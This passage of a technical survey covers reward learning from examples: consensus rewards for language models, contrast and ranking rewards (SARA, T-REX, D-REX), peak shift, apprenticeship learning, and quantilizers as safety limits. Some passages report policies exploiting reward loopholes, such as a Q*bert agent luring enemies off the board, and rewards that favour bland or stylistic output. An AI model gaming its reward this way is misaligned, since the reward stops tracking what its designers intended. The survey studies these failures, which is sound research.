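Lin and colleagues found that the damage happens early and is hard to undo. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer at first received about 58% of the votes. By the last third of training, it received almost none. They could predict this decline without knowing the correct answers, because the majority answer changed often at first and then stopped changing. They used this signal to weaken or skip risky updates and gave common minority answers a small reward, which together raised Llama's average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%.

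*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) predicted before training began which answer would win. The questions were multiple choice with ten options, and a question counted as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. Training continued on 1,792 decided questions, and no other option overtook the winner in any of them.

The outcome depends partly on luck. If two options start out almost equally likely, a few early samples can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In the simplest version of their model, where the score of each option changes independently, the runner-up wins with probability

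P(Z > gap / (σ√η))

Z is a random number from a standard normal distribution, gap is the initial score difference between the two leading options, η is the training step size, and σ measures the noise in the votes. In one simulated question with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time. In a real network, raising one option's score also changes the other options' scores. A version that included this effect predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

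For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models, the leading option was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. On those questions, training leads to the right answer only if chance overturns the initial majority. The experiments used single-letter answers without written reasoning, so lock-in may be less strict when a model writes long solutions.

### Ways to help a correct minority

A correct answer with few votes can still win if the reward uses more than the vote count. In *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026), solutions with the same final answer support each other more strongly if their reasoning is similar and the model gave their words high probability. Suppose 8 solutions reach the right answer and 24 reach the same wrong one. Based on similarity of reasoning alone, the correct group wins only if its members support each other (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as strongly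 as the wrong group's members do. The required ratio is lower if the model gave higher probability to the words in the correct solutions.

Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, this method improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for a plain majority vote. The small difference suggests that correct answers rarely stand out when they are in the minority. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that confidence is misleading when the model is systematically overconfident in its wrong answers.

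An outside check can correct a shared bias that the model's own answers can't reveal. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model translate each solution into a short program, ran the program, and gave extra votes to solutions whose answers matched its output. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% accuracy on AIME 2024 with this method, compared with 15.8% with the plain vote, and 74.6% on MATH-500, compared with 73.0%. But the check rewards correctness directly, so the improvement comes from breaking premise 4 (that nothing else in training rewards quality), not from averaging.

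### Closeness to the center of a model's own answers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, turn the consensus reward back into an embedding distance. Their model writes several solutions to each question, and the method uses the network's internal state at the end of each solution as its embedding. It rescales these embeddings to length one and averages them, then recomputes the average several times, giving less weight to solutions far from the current average. Solutions closer to the final average get higher rewards.

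They justify this with 1,000 solutions to a grade-school mathematics problem. The 913 correct solutions were on average 0.249 from the center, and 34 incorrect ones averaged 1.029. However, more than 90% of the solutions were correct, so the center was bound to lie among the correct ones. The example shows that wrong answers can be outliers when they are rare, but not what happens when most solutions share the same mistake.

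On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-4B scored 82.3% with the reward and 79.9% with one that checked answers by rule. On the harder MATH problems, the reported advantage is much larger, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model scoring 78.5% with the reward and 42.1% with the rule-based one. But a smaller model scored 55.6% on MATH with the rule-based reward, which suggests that something went wrong in the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rule-based run.

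### Consensus in open-ended text

Two good summaries rarely use the same words, so a designer can't simply count votes for each one. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, instead reward each text for its average similarity to all the texts that the model wrote for the same request:

r(yᵢ) = (u(yᵢ, y₁) + … + u(yᵢ, y_G)) / G

Here G is the number of texts, and u is BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two sentences are. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique, uses the same score without any training. It generates many texts for each request and returns the one with the highest average similarity. The table compares the two approaches on translation from English, scored by COMET, and on news summaries, scored by word overlap with a human summary. The translation scores are averages over three target languages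 and two models.

| Method | Translation | Summaries by Llama | Summaries by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.616 | 0.362 | 0.231 |
| Training with random rewards | 0.638 | 0.329 | 0.226 |
| Choosing the most central of the untrained model's texts | 0.711 | 0.365 | 0.247 |
| Training with the consensus reward | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.247 |

The trained models matched or beat the most central of many texts by the untrained models, even though they wrote only one text per request. The difference was clear for Llama's summaries, where the trained model scored higher on 384 of 500 articles. Training can make better texts more likely, whereas choosing among existing texts can't produce anything better than the best of them. The random rewards account for about a fifth of the improvement in translation, so that part probably has nothing to do with consensus.

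Both scores compare the output with human references, and the study didn't include human ratings. The results therefore show that consensus can produce better output than the model typically does, but not whether that output can be better than good human writing.

The examples are the model's own outputs, so their center moves as the model changes, and no fixed set of examples limits the reward. But nothing ensures that a higher reward means better output. A model that writes the same bland sentence every time would get a perfect similarity score. Ichihara and colleagues found that summaries improved for most of the models they tried but got worse for the two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They caution that the method can reinforce a model's shortcomings if its samples don't include enough good and varied texts.

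## Rewards that also use rejected or ranked examples

An average of good examples doesn't show which changes would be improvements. Designers often have rejected examples too, because a person who picks the better of two performances also marks the other as worse. A reward that uses both kinds of example can favor behavior better than every example. When it does, premise 1 of the ceiling argument, that the reward falls as behavior moves away from the examples, is false.

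### Subtracting one distance from another

In the two-score case, suppose the preferred examples are again centered at (7, 0), and a set of rejected examples is centered at (3, 0). A designer can reward distance from the rejected center and penalize distance from the preferred one. For behavior with quality q and style s, this gives

r = (q − 3)² + s² − (q − 7)² − s² = 8q − 40

The squared terms and the style terms cancel, so the reward keeps rising with quality and has no peak. The center of the preferred examples scores 16, and the best example, with a quality of 8, scores 24. Behavior with a quality of 9, better than any example, scores 32.

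For any preferred center p and rejected center n, the same subtraction gives

r(x) = 2x · (p − n) + a constant

The reward rises steadily in the direction from the rejected examples to the preferred ones. This is the ideal-direction model of human categories again, but with the direction supplied by the labels. In the diet-food case, rejected foods averaging 200 calories would be enough to establish that fewer calories are better, so the formula would score a food with no calories highest.

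The direction includes every difference between the two groups, whether or not it matters. If the rejected examples are centered at (3, 2), the reward becomes 8q − 4s − 36. Lowering the style score by two points then increases the reward as much as raising quality by one, and the change in style may be much easier for a policy to make.

The reward's shape also depends on how the two squared distances are weighted. If the squared distance from the rejected center has β times the weight of the squared distance from the preferred center, with β below 1, the reward has a peak again, at a quality of (7 − 3β)/(1 − β). With β = 0.2 the peak is at 8, the quality of the best example, and with β = 0.5 it is at 11. If β is greater than 1, the reward grows without limit in every direction, including toward lower quality. With β = 2, a quality of 9 scores 68, but a quality of −12 scores 89.

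With cosine similarity, the reward stops increasing at a certain angle past the preferred center. If all embeddings have length one, cos(x, p) − cos(x, n) is highest where x points in the direction of p − n. If the preferred center p and the rejected center n are 60° apart, that direction is 60° beyond p, on the side away from n. The reward is 0.5 at p, rises to 1 at the peak, and falls back to 0.5 after another 60°. In general, the peak is past p by 90° minus half the angle between the centers, so the overshoot is largest when the two groups are hard to tell apart. Halving the weight on the rejected center reduces the overshoot in the 60° case from 60° to 30°.

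### Is this still a similarity reward?

The formula uses nothing but closeness to examples, so in its ingredients it is a similarity reward. In its effect it is closer to a classifier. Rajaram and colleagues make the connection explicit by modeling the probability that people would prefer a behavior as

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[cos(x, p) − cos(x, n)]))

This is a standard formula for sorting things into two groups. Like the decision-bound model of typicality, it favors clear members of a category over central ones. So the complaint that similarity rewards favor typical behavior applies mainly to rewards built from preferred examples alone.

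Adding rejected examples doesn't always remove the ceiling, though. *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built a reward model for language models from prototypes of chosen and rejected answers, so that it would need fewer human ratings. The method replaces an answer's embedding with a weighted average of prototypes, giving nearby ones more weight, and scores that average with a linear formula. If the finished model scores new answers the same way, even an answer better than every prototype can't score higher than the highest-scoring one, because its score is a weighted average of the prototypes' scores.

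### Peak shift and caricatures

Animals and people who learn from contrasting examples also respond most strongly to something beyond the examples. This effect is called peak shift, and Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe it as a widespread finding in animal learning. Hanson first demonstrated it in the late 1950s with pigeons that got food for pecking at a 550-nanometer light but not at one with a slightly longer wavelength. When later shown a range of colors, they pecked most at about 540 nanometers, a color that had never earned them food. Pigeons trained only on the rewarded color pecked most at that color.

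A classic explanation, due to Spence, is that the animal's tendency to respond spreads to colors near the rewarded one, while its tendency to hold back spreads to colors near the unrewarded one. Its behavior reflects the difference. In the two-score case, with style left out, such a reward could be

r = exp(−(q − 7)²/8) − exp(−(q − 3)²/8)

The reward peaks at a quality of about 7.4, which is better than the center but worse than the best example, at 8. A quality of 9 scores lower than a quality of 7. If the rejected examples are closer, at 6, the peak moves to about 8.5, above the best example. With this kind of formula, near misses are more useful as rejected examples than obvious failures.

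Livesey and McLaren found that human participants' responses could change during a test from following physical similarity to following a rule they could put into words. A rule such as "the bluer, the better" has no peak, just like the difference of squared distances.

Experiments with faces show how much the contrast between categories matters. Psychologists blended photographs of two bald men into a series of ten evenly spaced faces, then assigned the first five to one category and the last five to the other. The middle face of each five was the category's prototype. The face farthest from the other category was its caricature, which exaggerated the differences between the two categories.

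In one experiment, 62 students sorted the faces 600 times, with feedback, into "club members" and "not club members." In another, 66 students studied all of category A before seeing any of category B, then sorted the faces without feedback. The table shows how often they were right.

| Category | Prototype | Caricature |
|---|---|---|
| Club members | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Not club members | 68.6% | 78.6% |
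| Studied first | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| Studied second | 68.1% | 73.3% |

Students did best with the caricature when they had reason to think of a category in terms of how it differed from the other. When they learned a category on its own, they did slightly better with the prototype. A caricature might be easier to sort in any case because it is farther from the boundary between the categories, but that can't explain why its advantage depended on the label and the order of study, since the psychologists swapped the two sets of faces between groups of students.

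Both lines of research show that contrast moves the preferred point away from the rejected examples, but neither measured quality. The 540-nanometer light was no better for the pigeons than the 550-nanometer one, and a caricature is not a better face. The shift is an improvement only if quality increases in that direction.

### Similarity as Reward Alignment

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether subtracting similarity to rejected behavior helps in practice. Their method, Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA), starts with 100 to 500 pairs of short recordings of simulated robots, in which people have marked the better recording of each pair. It puts the better recordings in one set and the worse ones in another, and ignores which recordings were paired. It then works as follows:

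1. A network converts each recording, a list of the robot's states and actions over 100 steps, into a vector.
2. The method randomly splits the vectors of each set into two halves. A second network merges each half into a single vector.
3. Training pulls the two preferred vectors together, pulls the two non-preferred vectors together, and pushes the preferred and non-preferred ones apart. It draws new halves in every round, so the networks have to find what the preferred recordings have in common.
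4. After training, the networks merge all the preferred recordings into one vector of 16 numbers. The reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between this vector and the embedding of the robot's behavior so far.

Rajaram and colleagues also tried contrasting individual recordings instead of merged sets. With 10% of the labels wrong, this lowered the score of Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 83.7 to 65.2 on one dataset. A score of 0 means random behavior, and 100 is roughly expert level.

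The paper originally defined the reward as α cos(x, p) − β cos(x, n), where p and n are the vectors for the preferred and non-preferred sets. On the same dataset, with correct labels, using only similarity to the preferred set scored 84.7, subtracting half the similarity to the non-preferred set scored 84.2, and using only dissimilarity to the non-preferred set scored 83.9. The paper concluded that the weights made no real difference and dropped the subtraction.

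This is not very surprising, because training had already pushed the two vectors apart. If it pushed them 180° apart, then cos(x, n) equals −cos(x, p), and all these versions rank behavior identically. The overshoot is then also zero, so the reward peaks exactly at the preferred vector. The rejected recordings affect the reward earlier, during training, by determining which differences the embedding captures. Whether behavior better than the examples scores lower than they do depends on where the network places it. A network that captures only whether behavior is preferred might place it right at the peak.

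Another SARA experiment shows that the rejected examples can teach a style as easily as a skill. A simulated arm had to reach a target. In all the preferred examples it moved counterclockwise, while in the rejected ones it took whichever way was shorter. With the SARA reward added to the reward for reaching the target, the arm moved counterclockwise to a small target that appeared in none of the preferred examples, even though the clockwise path was shorter. The reward carried over to this harder task, and it made the arm slower because the labels favored counterclockwise movement over the shorter path.

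The main experiments compared SARA with three other methods on six tasks. Preference Transformer learns a reward that ranks the better recording of each pair higher. A variant of it also discards the worst-fitting labels during training. DPPO trains a policy from the preferences without learning a reward. All the policies learned from fixed sets of recorded behavior. The table gives average scores when 0% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

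| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer, discarding labels | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

SARA's advantage is mostly that it is robust to wrong labels. With correct labels, it does about as well as Preference Transformer on average, but on one dataset with many expert recordings it did clearly worse, scoring 80.5 compared with 89.6 for Preference Transformer and 108.1 for DPPO. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that rewards based on rankings can do better when the data are good, and they recommend SARA when the labelers aren't experts.

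They didn't compare any of these scores with the quality of the preferred recordings, so the results can't show whether a policy surpassed its examples. They compared the scores with those of policies trained on the true reward, which averaged 76.2. SARA matched that average, but 76.2 isn't the best possible score, because learning from a fixed collection is unreliable even with the true reward.

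### Learning from rankings

A designer who can rank the preferred examples may not need rejected ones. Suppose the reward in the two-score case is a weighted sum, a·q + b·s, and people rank (8, 0) above (7, −1) and (7, −1) above (6, 1). The first ranking requires a + b > 0, and the second requires a − 2b > 0. Together they make a positive, so any reward of this form that fits the rankings scores (9, 0) above the best example, (8, 0).

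*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* applied this idea to neural networks in 2019. Brown and colleagues called the method T-REX. A network assigns a reward to every state, and the total R for a performance is the sum over its states. The network's predicted probability that performance B ranks above performance A is

P(B above A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Training adjusts the network to give the actual rankings a high probability. The formula doesn't measure closeness to a demonstration, so behavior better than the best demonstration can get a higher reward.

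The T-REX experiments used eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained policies. The network's input was the screen with the score hidden. In one version the true scores determined the rankings, and in another, crowd workers watched pairs of videos and judged which player did better. The table shows the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, crowd workers' rankings |
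|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with true rankings and in five with the workers' rankings. The workers' majority vote was right for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. It was least accurate for Enduro, where the trained policy scored almost nothing. With demonstrations by novice human players, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

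Brown and colleagues also checked the reward by having the network score performances much better than any demonstration. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, its predictions tracked the true scores well beyond the range of the demonstrations. This is some of the best evidence that a reward learned from mediocre examples can correctly favor behavior better than those examples.

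In Q\*bert, the predictions tracked the true scores poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The policy had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. So the largest improvement in the table is weak evidence that the reward is good.

T-REX could outperform the demonstrations while keeping their style. In HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot runs forward, the worst set of demonstrations showed the robot crawling, and the best demonstration in that set covered a distance of 12.5. The T-REX policy also crawled, but it covered 46.9. A policy trained on the true reward covered 199.

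### Rankings from added noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and sometimes they are too similar to rank. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, also from 2019, Brown and colleagues produce the rankings automatically with D-REX. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then makes the policy act at random some of the time. Performances with more random actions are ranked lower, on the assumption that they are worse. For Atari games, they used five levels of randomness, from 2% to 100%, and recorded 20 performances at each. T-REX then learns a reward from these rankings.

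The noisy performances serve as rejected examples that nobody had to label. A feature of the game that becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably desirable, and one that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. But random noise reveals only the faults that random actions produce. If every demonstration contains the same bad habit, adding noise makes that habit rarer, so the learned reward may treat it as desirable.

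D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. In HalfCheetah it scored 973 and the only demonstration scored 188. In Breakout it scored 95, compared with 59 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. The Q\*bert score of 22,544 came from a known loophole in the game.

The same paper proves a condition under which a learned reward is sure to produce a policy better than the demonstrations' average. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights add up to at most 1 in absolute value. The condition is

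J(best possible policy) − J(demonstrations) > D + 2ε / (1 − γ)

J is the true quality, as before, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. D is the largest difference, for any feature, between how much of it the trained policy accumulates and how much the best possible policy does. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the true reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, so the highest possible quality is 100. If D is zero and the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the demonstrations need to be more than 2 points below the best possible quality. If the learned reward can be off by 0.1, they need to be more than 20 points below.

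An improvement is therefore easier to guarantee when the demonstrations are poor, as long as the reward is accurate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for improvement, and meeting it doesn't guarantee beating the best demonstration. Designers can't check whether it holds without knowing the true reward, and the learned reward's error has to be small even in states that no demonstrator visited.

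Brown and colleagues also show why rankings improve accuracy. Many different rewards make a given policy the best one, but each comparison rules some of them out. If the comparisons are random, each one eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so seven eliminate 99%. Real comparisons between similar performances are less informative. The two rankings in the two-score case still allow weights of a = 1 and b = −0.9. Under that reward, behavior with a quality of 0 and a style of −20 scores 18, twice as much as behavior with a quality of 9 and a style of 0.

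### Knowing which features are good

An older guarantee doesn't require rankings or rejected examples, but it does require knowing which features are desirable. It builds on a method by Abbeel and Ng, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known features such as a car's speed and whether it avoids collisions. The method searches for a policy that accumulates the same amount of each feature as the expert, so the policy's quality is almost equal to the expert's whatever the weights are.

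Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* points out that this guarantee works in both directions, so the learner will do almost as well as the expert but also "almost as badly." This is the closest the literature comes to proving the ceiling. If quality depends only on the features, matching the features means matching the quality.

Their own method assumes that every weight is at least zero, so that more of any feature is never worse. It looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert:

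v = the maximum over policies of the minimum over features i of (μᵢ(policy) − μᵢ(expert))

Here μᵢ is the discounted total of feature i. Suppose the expert accumulates 5 units of speed and 3 of safety, and another policy accumulates 6 and 5. The other policy is ahead by at least 1 on both features, so it is better by at least 1 under any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Syed and Schapire prove that with enough demonstrations and computation, their method very probably finds a policy whose quality is at least the expert's plus v, minus a small error. The advantage v is never negative, since the learner can always do at least as well as the expert.

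The method can improve on the expert only because designers know whether each feature is good or bad. If they don't know this about a feature, they can include both the feature and its negative. But then any gain in one is a loss in the other, so v is zero and the method is only guaranteed to match the expert.

In a small driving simulation, one expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The feature-matching method reproduced both numbers exactly. A learner trained with Syed and Schapire's method drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. It behaved exactly the same when trained without an expert, so the bad examples contributed nothing. Examples from a fast but careless expert did help. The learner drove as fast as that expert, with 0.5 collisions per second instead of 1.1, whereas without an expert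 it drove at medium speed.

Rejected and ranked examples can be seen as a way to estimate these signs from data when nobody can state them in advance. But the estimates can be wrong, as when a difference in style becomes part of the reward.

### The case for staying near the examples

A reward that keeps rising beyond the examples predicts the quality of behavior that nobody has judged. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the T-REX reward produced a policy that scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong, it favored long games that neither side won clearly. Ant, a four-legged robot, traveled a distance of 7 after training on demonstrations that reached up to 55. A reward that peaks at the examples would be less likely to fail this way, because it would penalize unfamiliar behavior whether that behavior was better or worse than the examples.

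Optimization makes such errors more serious. If a reward scores 999 unfamiliar behaviors correctly but scores one far too high, a policy that maximizes the reward will choose that one. To prevent this, two proposals from AI safety research limit how far a system can depart from familiar behavior.

Taylor (2016) proposed the first in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of behavior that people consider reasonably safe, such as a policy that imitates human examples. It ranks the behaviors in this distribution by reward and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 10%, instead of the single best. With a 10% cutoff, no behavior is more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. If the base policy does something disastrous once in 100,000 attempts, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000, even if the disaster wrongly gets the highest reward.

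Choosing the highest-scoring of ten samples from an imitation policy has the same property, since it makes any output at most ten times as likely. This limit assumes that each sample is a complete sequence of actions. If a system instead picks separately from the top half at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

Yudkowsky's conservative concepts apply the same caution to categories. An ordinary classifier learns a simple boundary between positive and negative examples, which can leave a large unexplored region on the positive side. In the two-score case, the difference of squared distances puts the boundary at a quality of 5 and counts everything above it as good, however strange. Yudkowsky suggests learning a boundary that is simple but also encloses as little as possible beyond the positive examples. A system asked to make burritos would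 then make ones much like those it had seen and avoid unfamiliar things that an ordinary classifier might label as burritos.

Conservative concepts largely give up improvement over the examples, which is the obvious objection to both proposals. A tight boundary around the three preferred examples would run from 6 to 8 in quality and from −1 to 1 in style, which excludes (9, 0). A designer can reduce this loss by drawing the boundary only around results, such as a tidy table, and leaving the system free to achieve them faster.

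Quantilizers give up less. If the quality of the base policy's behavior is normally distributed around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward ranks it correctly, the top 10% averages about 8.8 and the top 1% about 9.7. Both are better than the typical example, and possibly better than the best. But going from 10% to 1% gains less than one point and makes the worst-case risk ten times as high. Quantilizers also can't find behavior that the base policy would practically never produce, such as a new technique.

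Whether that drawback is acceptable depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. A simulated robot that falls over can try again, so its designer can reward behavior far beyond the examples and see what happens. A limit may be better for a robot that works near people. For example, the designer could use the contrast reward only within a fixed distance of the preferred center. With a limit of 2 in the two-score case, the highest-scoring behavior is (9, 0), one point better than the best example. People could then judge the new behavior and add it to the preferred or rejected examples before the designer increases the limit.

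A method by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which Brown and colleagues compare with T-REX, provides some evidence for repeated judging. It starts from demonstrations and requests more comparisons while the policy is learning. In these experiments it requested 3,400, which were judged by the true score in place of a human. In Pong, it scored 19 out of a possible 21, while its best demonstration scored 0 and the T-REX policy scored −2. It beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were much better than T-REX's in most games, so the comparison isn't a fair test of either method.
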